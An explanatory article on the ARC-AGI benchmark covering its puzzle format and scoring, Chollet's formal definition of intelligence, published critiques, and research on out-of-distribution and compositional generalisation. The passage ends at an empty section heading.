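# The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation

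## What is an ARC task, and how is it scored?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI) is a series of benchmarks for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in November 2019, and a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, now runs the series. The problems in the first two versions are visual puzzles, much like the pattern questions in an IQ test. The solver sees a few coloured grids, each beside a transformed copy, works out the transformation, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows its own rule, and the puzzles that decide the official score stay hidden so that neither a system nor its developers can prepare for them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Chollet means a system that can acquire new skills as efficiently as a person can. His benchmark tests whether a system that has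 learned from examples can handle kinds of problems that its examples did not contain.

### The format

An ARC task is a single puzzle. It consists of a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs, for which the solver must produce the output. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives an average of 3.3 demonstrations per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives two to ten demonstrations, typically three, and one to three test inputs, typically one.

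A grid is a rectangle of cells, anywhere from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten symbols. The data files store the symbols as the digits 0 to 9. People see them as colours, and the matching of colours to digits is arbitrary. The output can differ in size from the input, so the solver has to settle the height and width of the answer before filling in any cells. Even a 3 by 3 grid has a billion (10^9) possible fillings, so blind guessing is hopeless.

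A task comes with no written instructions, so the solver must infer the whole rule from the demonstrations. Chollet designed the tasks to require no language or facts about the world, only elementary notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. He calls these the Core Knowledge priors, after work in developmental psychology on what young children already understand.

### A worked task

The following task is invented, and smaller than most real ones, but it has the same parts. Zero stands for an empty cell.

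```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
input     output      input     output      input     output
1 0 0     0 0 2       3 3 0     0 2 2       4 0 0     ? ? ?
1 1 0     0 2 2       0 3 0     0 2 0       4 0 0     ? ? ?
1 0 0     0 0 2       0 0 0     0 0 0       4 4 0     ? ? ?
```

The rule is to flip the grid left to right, then turn every non-zero cell into a 2. For the test input, this gives the rows 0 0 2, 0 0 2 and 0 2 2.

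Now suppose that a solver looks only at the first demonstration. Turning the grid through half a circle and then recolouring it explains that pair perfectly, because the shape in it looks the same upside down. The second demonstration refutes this rule. A half-turn sends the shape to the bottom right corner, while the correct output has it at the top right:

```
half-turn     correct
0 0 0         0 2 2
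0 2 0         0 2 0
0 2 2         0 0 0
```

A subtler mistake is to infer the rule "flip the grid, change every 1 and every 3 into a 2, and leave all other colours alone". This rule reproduces both demonstration outputs exactly, but it gives a wrong answer on the test input because it leaves the 4s unchanged. A person prefers "everything becomes a 2" because it is simpler, and a machine needs some way to arrive at the same preference.

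Nguyen and Trinh (2026) note in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that a computer-written program can fit every demonstration and still fail on the test input. When they generated practice tasks, they accepted only those where the closest rival rules they had drawn up failed on at least two of the six pairs. The invented task above would not pass, because the rule about 1s and 3s fails only on the test.

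### What counts as a correct answer

An output earns credit only if it matches the correct grid exactly, in height, width and the colour of every cell. If a solver applied the half-turn rule to the test input above, its output would have seven of nine cells correct and score nothing. Some teams track the share of correct cells during development, and ARC Prize's guide describes this as an extra indicator, but it doesn't count towards the official score.

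The solver, whether a person or a machine, gets two attempts at each test input. Chollet's original rules allowed three, to cover slight ambiguities and slips in entering an answer by hand. ARC Prize (2025), in its post launching the second version, gave similar reasons for allowing two. Some tasks are explicitly ambiguous and take two guesses to settle, and the second attempt also allows for ambiguity that the task's author did not intend. In the worked task, a cautious solver could submit the all-2s answer first and the answer that leaves the 4s unchanged second.

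In 2019 Chollet counted a task as solved only if the solver got every test output right, and the score was the fraction of tasks solved. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, give credit for each test output separately and then average. A solver that gets one of a task's two test outputs right therefore earns partial credit, where it would have earned nothing under the 2019 rule. This affects a fair number of tasks, since the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 have 172 test inputs in total.

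### Some terms from machine learning

Most systems tried on ARC are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, its developers feed it examples with known answers, the training data, and adjust the weights step by step until its outputs come close to those answers. They then measure how well it does on test data, which are further examples they held back from training. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe training as gradually shaping a curve, which the finished network uses to approximate the answer to each new input. A network overfits when it memorises its examples instead of learning a general pattern, so that it does well on the training data and badly on the test data.

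ARC uses the word "training" at two levels. The benchmark includes a public set of training tasks that developers can use as they like, and the demonstration pairs in each task's file are also labelled "train". Each task is therefore its own small learning problem, with about three examples.

The distribution of a data set is the range of cases it covers and how common each one is. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a network can often succeed by filling in between examples it has seen. Out-of-distribution data differ from the training data in structure and not only in detail. If a network has trained on ten thousand tasks that all flip a grid and recolour it, another such task is in-distribution, even with a new shape and a new colour. A task in which coloured cells drop to the bottom edge of the grid is out-of-distribution for this network, although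 a child would find it no harder.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It answers a question by predicting one piece at a time and adding each to the text so far. Researchers can give the model an ARC grid as rows of digits, and it writes its answer in the same form. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as a collection of ARC tasks.

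The same model can score quite differently depending on how testers run it. For its public leaderboard, ARC Prize sends a commercial model the task and the model returns a grid, by default without running code or searching the web. Entrants to the yearly competition submit a complete solver that must work through all the hidden tasks offline, on four graphics processors, in at most twelve hours. Nguyen and Trinh worked under that limit with an openly available language model, Qwen3.8-27B. They first scored 26.81 per cent, whereas ARC Prize had measured about 42 per cent for the base model with no time limit. They eventually reached 44.03 per cent. Most of the gain came from how they ran the model during the twelve hours, and less came from further training.

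In the ARC literature, a program is usually an explicit sequence of steps that turns an input grid into an output grid. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small set of operations for building such programs. For example, a DSL could have eleven operations: flip left to right, rotate by 180 degrees, and recolour all non-zero cells to one of the nine non-zero colours (one operation per colour). This gives 11 × 11 = 121 two-step programs, and a computer can try them all on the worked task almost instantly. Four reproduce the first demonstration, and two of those also reproduce the second. These two differ only in whether the flip or the recolouring comes first.

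Useful languages are far larger. Nguyen and Trinh built one whose programs each pick out a single object in the grid, alter its shape and draw the result. It allows 129,600 programs, and one part of their next version allows 88.4 million.

### Who makes the benchmark, and its three versions

Chollet wrote the 2019 paper alone. In April 2024 he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose president is Greg Kamradt. The foundation builds new versions of the benchmark, tests commercial models and holds a yearly competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It is funded by donations, some from AI companies. The foundation states in its testing policy that donors get no privileged access to the hidden tasks and no say in what it tests or publishes.

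The first version, ARC-AGI-1, is the set of grid tasks from 2019. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same file format and harder tasks. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe one in which the solver must crop the input to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the one before, so the solver cannot place the fifth object without first placing the other four. The grids are also larger. The median grid of 2019 was 9 cells high and 10 wide, while Nguyen and Trinh found a median of 361 cells, equal to a 19 by 19 square, among the inputs of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks.

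ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, drops the demonstration pairs. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents it as a collection of turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to work out what the game is and what counts as winning from the way the grid responds, over at least six levels. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

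Chollet told Sherwood News (*the toughest ai benchmark just got a whole lot tougher*) that a fourth and a fifth version were in preparation and that a new one would appear every year. Most AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, but scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 have risen faster. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) reports competition scores of 87.22 out of 100 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 out of 100 on ARC-AGI-3 for a system that runs offline on an openly available language model.

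## What is the benchmark meant to measure?

Chollet designed the benchmark to measure intelligence, which he defined as the ability to acquire skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had long measured how well a system performs a given task and had taken this skill as a sign of intelligence. In his view, a test of one finished skill reveals little about the ability to acquire skills.

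### Why skill is not enough

Researchers once expected that a machine able to beat a chess champion would need something like general reasoning. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, mostly by searching through huge numbers of moves, and its program was useless for anything else. Chess skill is reasonable evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it using abilities that serve for much else. It is weaker evidence in a machine, because the developers may have built the skill in directly.

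According to Chollet, developers can give a system skill in two ways. They can build in priors, the knowledge a system has before it starts on a task, for instance by writing an expert's rules into the program. Or they can supply experience, the information it receives about the task while learning. With enough examples, even a program that copies the answer from the most similar stored case can do well at a fixed task. Chollet pointed to OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top professionals, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below that level had found reliable ways to win.

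The ARC Prize Foundation still relies on this argument. Its *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, because that definition measures skills. The foundation also borrows psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. ARC is meant to test fluid intelligence.

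### Degrees of generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and Chollet placed it on a spectrum. The lowest level involves no uncertainty, as with a noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible game. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known kind after seeing many others of that kind. Deep learning does this well when its training data cover the problem densely.

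Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met, across an open-ended range of domains. The only examples Chollet could give were humans and possibly some other species.

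A situation can also be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. Suppose a team studies the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and writes a special operation for each rule it finds. The finished program has never run on those tasks, so if it solves them, it has generalised in what Chollet calls the system-centric sense. But the developers, who had seen every rule, did the generalising. Developer-aware generalisation is stricter because it requires the situation to be new to both the system and its developers. The foundation therefore hides the scored tasks from people as well as from models.

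### The formal definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a chosen scope of tasks, "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". He expresses this as a formula in Section II.2.1 of the paper.

The formula describes a system learning a task in two phases. During training, the system responds to a series of situations, called its curriculum, and receives feedback. It then produces a skill program, which has to handle the task on its own, and evaluators score that program on further situations.

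Chollet measures information using algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. H(s) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs the string s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s given r as input. H(s | r) is close to zero when r contains everything needed to produce s, and about as large as H(s) when r is irrelevant. The difference between H(s) and H(s | r) therefore measures how much r reveals about s.

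Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in evaluation, and TrainSol the shortest program that performs optimally on the training curriculum. Three quantities follow:

```
Generalisation difficulty   GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Priors                      P  = [ H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS_0) ] / H(Sol)

Experience                  E  = Σ_t [ H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t) ] / H(Sol)
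```

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the best training-time program leaves unexplained. Near 0, whatever works in training also works in evaluation. Near 1, evaluation calls for something very different. (Chollet's verbal gloss has this backwards. He describes the fraction as the share that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the remainder, and only the formula makes a high value mean a hard task.)

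IS_0 is the intelligent system before training, so P is the share of the solution that the system contains from the start. IS_t is the system at step t of training, and data_t is the situation, response and feedback at that step. Each term in E measures how much information about the solution the new data add to what the system already holds. Irrelevant data add nothing, and neither does repeated information that the system has already absorbed. Information it failed to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

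The complete measure combines the three:

```
I(IS, scope) = Avg_T [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C ( P_C · GD / (P + E) ) ]
```

The remaining symbols are as follows.

- I(IS, scope) is the intelligence of the system IS over the chosen scope, and Avg_T averages over every task T in that scope.
- θ_T is the level of skill that counts as sufficient on task T.
- ω_T is a weight that puts scores from different tasks on one scale and reflects how much the evaluator values skill at T.
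- Σ_C adds up the curricula C after which the system reaches the required skill. P_C is the probability of each one and has nothing to do with the priors P. If a system succeeds after only some curricula, these probabilities add up to less than 1 and it loses credit.

Each task contributes the skill reached, multiplied by the difficulty of the generalisation and divided by all the information available to the system. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the threshold with the best achievable skill.

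### Two systems with the same skill

In an invented example, the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems, A and B, both start with 600 of those bits, so P is 0.6. Each of the ten training examples reveals a different 40 of the missing 400 bits. The shortest program that masters all ten examples accounts for those 400 bits but not the other 600, so GD is 0.6. Both systems always reach the required skill, and ω_T · θ_T is 1.

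System A learns everything in each example the first time it sees it. Its experience is 10 × 40 = 400 bits, so E is 0.4 and its score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6.

System B retains only 10 bits of an example at each showing, so it has to go through the set four times. The four showings of an example contain 40, 30, 20 and 10 bits that B lacks, which makes 100 bits per example and 1,000 bits in all. E is 1.0, and the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.0) = 0.375.

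A and B would score the same on an ordinary benchmark because they end with the same skill. A scores much higher under the formula because B used two and a half times as much relevant information to reach that skill. Repeating the same examples leaves generalisation difficulty (GD) unchanged, because the shortest program that fits them stays the same. If B's trainers had given it a wider variety of examples instead, GD would probably have fallen, which would also have lowered B's score.

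The developers of a third system have written the entire solution into it. Its priors are 1 and its experience is 0, so on this task it scores 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, the same as A. Their scores differ only in the average over the scope. The third system never reaches the required skill on tasks that its developers failed to anticipate, so it scores zero on them. The formula therefore needs a scope of tasks that the developers don't know in advance, or a hard-coded system can match an efficient learner.

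### What ARC uses in place of the formula

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable. No program can return, for every string, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true value.

Generalisation difficulty (GD) also depends on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program does. Theorists usually ignore this dependence because the lengths in two languages never differ by more than a constant. But GD is a ratio, and adding a constant to both lengths can change it greatly. In the example above, GD is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6. If a different language made both lengths 9,000 bits greater, GD would be 9,600 / 10,000, or 0.96, with no change in the task. Gurevich's own example goes from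 1/100 to almost exactly 1. Gurevich accepts that a researcher could fix one language with little knowledge built into it, but the lengths would still be uncomputable. Gurevich concludes that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on the mathematics, though the mathematics can still serve as inspiration.

ARC is scored by counting solved tasks, not by computing the formula, and it is designed to keep the quantities in the denominator low. Each task gives only about three demonstrations, which limits experience. Chollet published a list of the priors that the tasks assume. Every task follows its own rule, and the scored tasks are hidden, which is meant to keep generalisation difficulty above zero. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether high ARC scores reflect the intended competence, equates the demonstrations with experience and the inferred rule with skill. "Skill acquisition" therefore refers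 to learning within a single task, not to a system's long-term training.

This design does not control for computing power. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) points out that a method that searches for solutions can always score higher with more computing power. A score therefore depends on the budget as well as the method. In December 2024 the foundation began to require cost figures alongside scores, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls cost per task an initial proxy for efficiency. OpenAI's model o3 cost about $26 per task in its cheaper configuration, while the foundation had paid people roughly $5 per task. Cost is a different measure from the information in Chollet's formula, although his 2019 paper did mention computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one might count.

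ARC-AGI-3, which counts the player's actions, comes closer to the formula. The foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that the count penalises blind trial and error and also reflects how much data the player needed. *ARC-AGI-3* also uses algorithmic complexity in a form that people can check. To test whether two games were different enough, the designers considered whether one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the games were probably too alike.

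### The Core Knowledge priors

A fair comparison of efficiency requires the solvers to start from similar knowledge. Chollet took his list of permitted priors from the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and sorted them into four groups.

- Objects: a solver should be able to see a grid as separate things, grouped by colour or by touching cells. Objects persist when noise or another object partly hides them, and they can affect each other by contact, as when a line grows until it hits a block and rebounds.
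- Goals: grids have no time in them, but a person can often read the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way around obstacles.
- Numbers: counting, sorting by size, comparing which shape is most common, and simple addition and subtraction, with quantities below about ten.
- Geometry and topology: lines and rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, connecting points, and being inside or outside a boundary.

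Chollet and colleagues note that children typically acquire this knowledge before age four, and that the public training tasks are meant to expose a solver to all of it. The list for ARC-AGI-3 is slightly different and includes simple physics such as gravity and bouncing.

ARC puzzles don't use language because a puzzle in English would handicap people who don't know English and any AI system that hadn't trained on a large body of text. Puzzles that required knowledge of history or local customs would raise the same problem. If a system solved such a puzzle, testers couldn't tell how much it had worked out and how much its developers had supplied. ARC-AGI-3 goes further and excludes letters, numerals, recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

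The tasks contain no language, but a language model has already learned language and has other priors far beyond those on the list. The demonstrations limit only what it can learn from the task itself. Chollet's design assumes that this extra knowledge helps little with a rule that nobody has seen before.

### Weaknesses that Chollet admitted

In section III.2 of the 2019 paper, Chollet lists the benchmark's faults. He had not measured the generalisation difficulty of any single task, or of the hidden set given the public one, and hoped to estimate it later from the results of many human solvers. He also had not shown that scores predict performance outside the test, which psychologists call validity. This would take large studies on people and, once AI systems could solve ARC, studies of whether high scorers were also more useful in the real world. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence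 of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which presents another reasoning benchmark, contrasts ARC's claim to measure general fluid intelligence with Chollet's admissions in the 2019 paper.

Chollet worried that there might be a shortcut for solving the benchmark without intelligence, because it had only 1,000 tasks and some of them might overlap in concept. He planned public competitions partly because entrants competing for a prize would soon find any such shortcut.

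The all-or-nothing scoring was coarse, and the format gave the solver little room to experiment. Chollet sketched an alternative in which the solver could ask for new test inputs, propose answers and receive feedback until it reliably got them right. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed. This would follow the formal definition more directly, since feedback is experience. The action count in ARC-AGI-3 is a step in the same direction.

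Finally, he conceded that his list of priors might be inexact or incomplete, and that the tasks might not follow it faithfully.

### Does ARC measure intelligence at all?

Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that ARC-AGI cannot serve as a benchmark for general intelligence. They accept Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but say that ARC fails to test it. Both worked at Lab42, the Swiss institute that ran the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023.

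Pfister and Jud argue that all ARC tasks are one kind of problem. The rules change, but the solver always has to pick a few operations from a small, finite stock and combine them. ARC tasks come already framed, whereas in much of life the harder part is deciding what matters in a situation and how to frame it. A solver can also test candidate rules on the demonstrations as often as its computing budget allows. A robot facing an unfamiliar coffee machine can't try every combination of buttons, because a wrong one spoils the drink. They attribute o3's high score to testing large numbers of candidate rules in this way.

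They overstate how much a solver can settle by trying out rules. In their account, a rule is correct exactly when it reproduces every demonstration. But the rule about 1s and 3s in the previous section's worked task reproduces every demonstration and still fails on the test input, so a solver also has to choose sensibly among the rules that fit. Their objection to the fixed framing is harder to answer for the grid tasks. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers it, since the player has to discover the goal and every action counts against the player's score.

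Pfister and Jud also object that ARC limits computing power during the test but ignores the computing power used in training beforehand. Some entrants in 2024 trained their systems on large numbers of artificial ARC tasks. The objection follows from Chollet's own formula, which has priors in the denominator. Everything such a system learned from the artificial tasks is part of its priors when it attempts a hidden task, but the ARC score leaves those priors out. Teams could also run their systems on the private set several hundred times and tune them to it. Pfister and Jud also found Chollet's list of priors incomplete, because several tasks need the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which he never mentions.

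Researchers also disagree about which problems a measure of intelligence should cover. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that no algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so any measure has to favour some class of them. Chollet chose the problems that matter to humans. Pfister and Jud would accept any world that has some regularity, and they propose a test across ten unknown simulated worlds, including Mars and a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. They acknowledge that people might not understand all of these worlds. The test would then lose ARC's evidence that a task is reasonable, which is that ordinary people can solve it.

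Other critics question how much we can learn from a score about how a system achieved it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a system that generates every output grid compatible with a task's constraints and has human workers mark the ones that fit Core Knowledge. The resulting score would partly measure the workers' intelligence. For similar reasons, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* treats a score as evidence of understanding only when it is accompanied by information about the mechanism that produced it.

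A system that solved every task legitimately would still show only part of what people mean by intelligence. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes reasoning as a core part of cognition but not the whole, and warns that rewarding only correct answers may steer research towards the wrong goal. Gurevich similarly regards efficient skill acquisition as one manifestation of intelligence. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know which real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to.

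Chollet has responded by claiming less for the benchmark. In the December 2024 post on o3, he called ARC a research tool and wrote that it is "not an acid test for AGI". In a remark that Willison (2025) reproduced, he described ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence. He said that failing it shows a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar problems, while passing it shows only that a system has some fluid intelligence. The foundation's website makes a stronger claim, that ARC-AGI is "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence".

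In the same 2024 post, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion does not depend on any particular set of tasks.

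## What is the closed-world assumption, and why does ARC challenge it?

ARC can test how well a system acquires skills only if training cannot cover the hidden tasks. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has succeeded most in domains that training can cover. Simon Ouellette, who entered the 2024 ARC competition, based an argument on this difference in *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024).

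In a closed-world domain, developers can sample the possibilities densely, so a new case almost always lies close to several old ones and a neural network can interpolate between them. Reading handwritten digits is close to a closed-world task, because there are only ten digits and, after tens of thousands of examples, a new 7 will look much like some earlier 7. In an open-world domain, the possibilities are too numerous to sample densely, so many new cases have no close neighbours. Ouellette wrote that deep learning often reaches or exceeds human ability in closed worlds and can do much worse in open ones.

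The closed-world assumption here is that the training data can cover the domain. ARC challenges it because its hidden tasks are meant to be "qualitatively distinct" from all the public ones. Ouellette takes this to mean that the programs that solve the test tasks differ in structure from those that solve the training tasks. Without that difference, a neural network alone would be enough.

More training on the same examples doesn't help a network produce new program structures. Ouellette trained a network to write programs one operation at a time, estimating the probability of each operation at each step. A sequence of operations that never occurred in training kept a probability near zero however long training continued. Longer training only raised the probability of structures that were already in the training examples.

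### The older meaning in logic and databases

Logicians and database designers first used the phrase with a different meaning. In Raymond Reiter's 1978 formalisation, any statement that a system cannot prove counts as false. If a company's database has no record of an employee called Sarah, the system concludes that no Sarah works there. Under the open-world assumption, the answer would be "unknown", because the records might be incomplete.

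Both uses of the term treat a body of data as complete. In logic, the assumption determines how to interpret a missing fact. In machine learning, it concerns whether the examples lie close enough together for a network to interpolate between them.

### Counting the possible tasks

Covering a domain with training data is practical when the domain is small. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studied networks on artificial tasks built from 50 symbols. The networks went from failing on new inputs to succeeding completely at around 20,000 training examples.

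ARC is much larger. Ouellette's first domain-specific language (DSL) had 74 primitives, or basic operations, such as rotating a grid, mirroring it, recolouring it, keeping only its top half, and letting the coloured cells fall to the bottom. In one experiment, Ouellette made practice examples by applying up to eight primitives in a row. For a separate model in another experiment, Ouellette generated about five million training examples.

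| Operations in the chain | Possible chains | Coverage from five million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,476 | about 900 examples per chain |
| 3 | 405,224 | about 12 examples per chain |
| 4 | 30 million | one example for every 6 chains |
| 5 | 2.2 billion | one example for every 440 chains |
| 8 | 9 × 10^14 | one example for every 180 million chains |

Each added operation multiplies the number of possible chains by 74, so five million examples cover three-step chains well, four-step chains poorly, and eight-step chains hardly at all.

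These counts are upper bounds, because different chains often do the same thing. Ouellette gives the example that three quarter-turns equal a single turn of 270 degrees. The DSL has five primitives that turn or mirror a grid. They form 390,625 chains of length eight, but these produce only eight different results, because a square has only eight orientations. Ouellette also generated one-step and two-step tasks and filtered out the redundant and nonsensical ones, which left 796 tasks from about 5,500 possible chains.

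The true number of distinct tasks is therefore far below 9 × 10^14, but it is still large. Going from one step to two multiplied Ouellette's filtered tasks roughly tenfold, rather than 74-fold. If every further step also multiplied them tenfold, there would be about 740 million eight-step tasks, or some 150 for each training example. This estimate also leaves out programs that branch. Some primitives take two grids, so a program can split a grid in half, mirror one half and merge the two again, which a simple chain can't do.

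Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, liken ARC tasks to the puzzles Mikhail Bongard published in 1967. Each of Bongard's puzzles has its own rule, so a solver has to invent the rule and cannot pick it from a list. They explain that this is why listing the common transformations and training a network to recognise which one a puzzle uses fails for Bongard's puzzles. Predicting the answer grid directly doesn't make the domain any smaller, since a grid of the largest size can be filled in 10^900 ways.

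Ouellette (2025) concedes in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* that, with unlimited computing power, someone could enumerate every program in a DSL and train a network on all of them. Even then, the closed-world assumption would hold only for tasks that the DSL can express.

### Three kinds of novelty

A task can be new to a solver because its grids are new, because it combines familiar operations in a new way, or because it needs an operation the solver has never encountered.

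In every ARC task, the test input is a grid that does not appear among the demonstrations. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between input and answer stays the same. An example is a familiar flip-and-recolour task on a larger grid with unfamiliar shapes. Ouellette's solver handled this kind of novelty fairly well because it could search through the operations its network was uncertain about.

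The hidden tasks mainly test new combinations. Ouellette made a set of examples by hand that arranged familiar operations in ways the training generator never had. The generator had tiled copies of a grid in a 2 by 2 block or a row of four, but never in a 2 by 4 block. It had made some tasks about picking out an object and others about tiling, but never one that tiled the object it picked out. It had also never applied more than two simple operations in a row, so one test task rotated the grid, doubled its width and then doubled its height.

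Chollet tried to keep wholly new operations out of ARC by limiting the tasks to the Core Knowledge priors. But the priors are human notions, and a program needs exact instructions. A child easily understands "a line rebounds when it hits a block", though no combination of Ouellette's 74 primitives expresses it. For the main experiments, Ouellette assumed that the DSL contained every operation the tasks needed. But it could express solutions to only 29 of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, so no search over its primitives could have solved the other 371.

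Whether a task needs a new operation or only a new combination of existing ones depends on the solver's primitives. A DSL without a half-turn can still produce one by flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom. A general programming language that reads and writes single cells can express every possible grid transformation, so a solver that uses one only ever needs new combinations. However, its programs are much longer, and it has a far larger space to search.

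### Learning the operations instead of the combinations

The coverage calculation assumes that a network can solve a task only after seeing something close to it. A learner that has mastered the 74 operations and the general procedure for applying one to the result of another would not need examples of every chain.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, worked out how many training tasks such a learner needs. Suppose that each task is a chain of T steps and that each step is one of D operations, which gives D^T possible tasks. They proved that an idealised learner can handle all of them, with a failure rate of at most 2 per cent, after training on this many randomly chosen tasks:

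```
D × ln(100 × D × T)
```

With 74 operations and eight steps, the formula gives about 813 training tasks, against the 9 × 10^14 possible ones.

They then tested real networks on strings of 15 bits. Each task has a secret set of positions, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1. With seven secret positions, there are about 6,400 possible tasks. A network trained on 122 of them answered more than 95 per cent of questions correctly on unseen tasks.

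This success depended on two conditions. First, the training data had to include the intermediate results, in this case the running answer after each secret position. Networks trained only on final answers did barely better than guessing, however many tasks they practised on. Second, the training tasks had to be well spread. In a smaller version with three secret positions, the researchers removed every training task whose middle position was 5, though 5 still appeared elsewhere. Accuracy on the removed tasks fell to 45.6 per cent, which is chance level. When they instead removed every task that used positions 4 and 6 together, accuracy stayed at 96.2 per cent, so the network could handle a new pairing of familiar positions.

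Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found the same dependence on intermediate results. They built chains from six functions, each a random table that replaces every letter with another. On chains absent from the training data, networks trained only on final outputs scored zero at every length from two to six, while networks also trained on the intermediate outputs were almost perfect. Accuracy fell for both when functions appeared in positions where they had been rare during training. In image recognition, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 27 to 95 per cent on unseen combinations of concepts. Training on a greater variety of combinations narrowed the gap, even with the same number of images.

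These experiments weaken Ouellette's argument as a claim about deep learning in general. The number of possible chains does not by itself put a domain out of reach if the training tasks are varied and the learner works in steps. But ARC makes both learning and inference harder than the theorem allows for. An ARC task shows only the first and last grids, not those in between. For the example above, the theorem also assumes at least 27 demonstrations of each new task, even when the operations are as easy to tell apart as possible, while ARC gives about three. That many demonstrations are enough to guarantee success, though a learner may need fewer. There is also no list of the operations in ARC, so nobody can check that a training set includes each of them in every position.

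Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, defend deep learning on different grounds. They agree that the possible transformations are nearly infinite, but they see this as an objection to searching through programs. In their view, critics look only at the finished network, whose weights no longer change. They argue that the network produces new abstractions together with its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. If the optimiser keeps adjusting the weights on the demonstrations of each new task, the system can form an abstraction that its earlier training did not supply.

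On this account, the earlier training supplies Core Knowledge and some useful habits, such as preferring a simple rule and checking a guess against every demonstration, but it doesn't have to contain the answers. Their system scored 58 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's private set, the highest score in 2024. That is strong evidence that a network can do well without dense coverage, but weaker evidence that the system formed new abstractions during the test, because they also found that it needed heavy training on ARC-style puzzles, many of them artificial. In the 2025 paper, Ouellette concluded that this kind of training mostly brings out knowledge that a model already has. ARC Prize describes the top-scoring prize entries of 2024 and 2025 as ordinary curve-fitting combined with adaptation at test time and extra, altered copies of the data.

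### Do the evaluation tasks contain new concepts?

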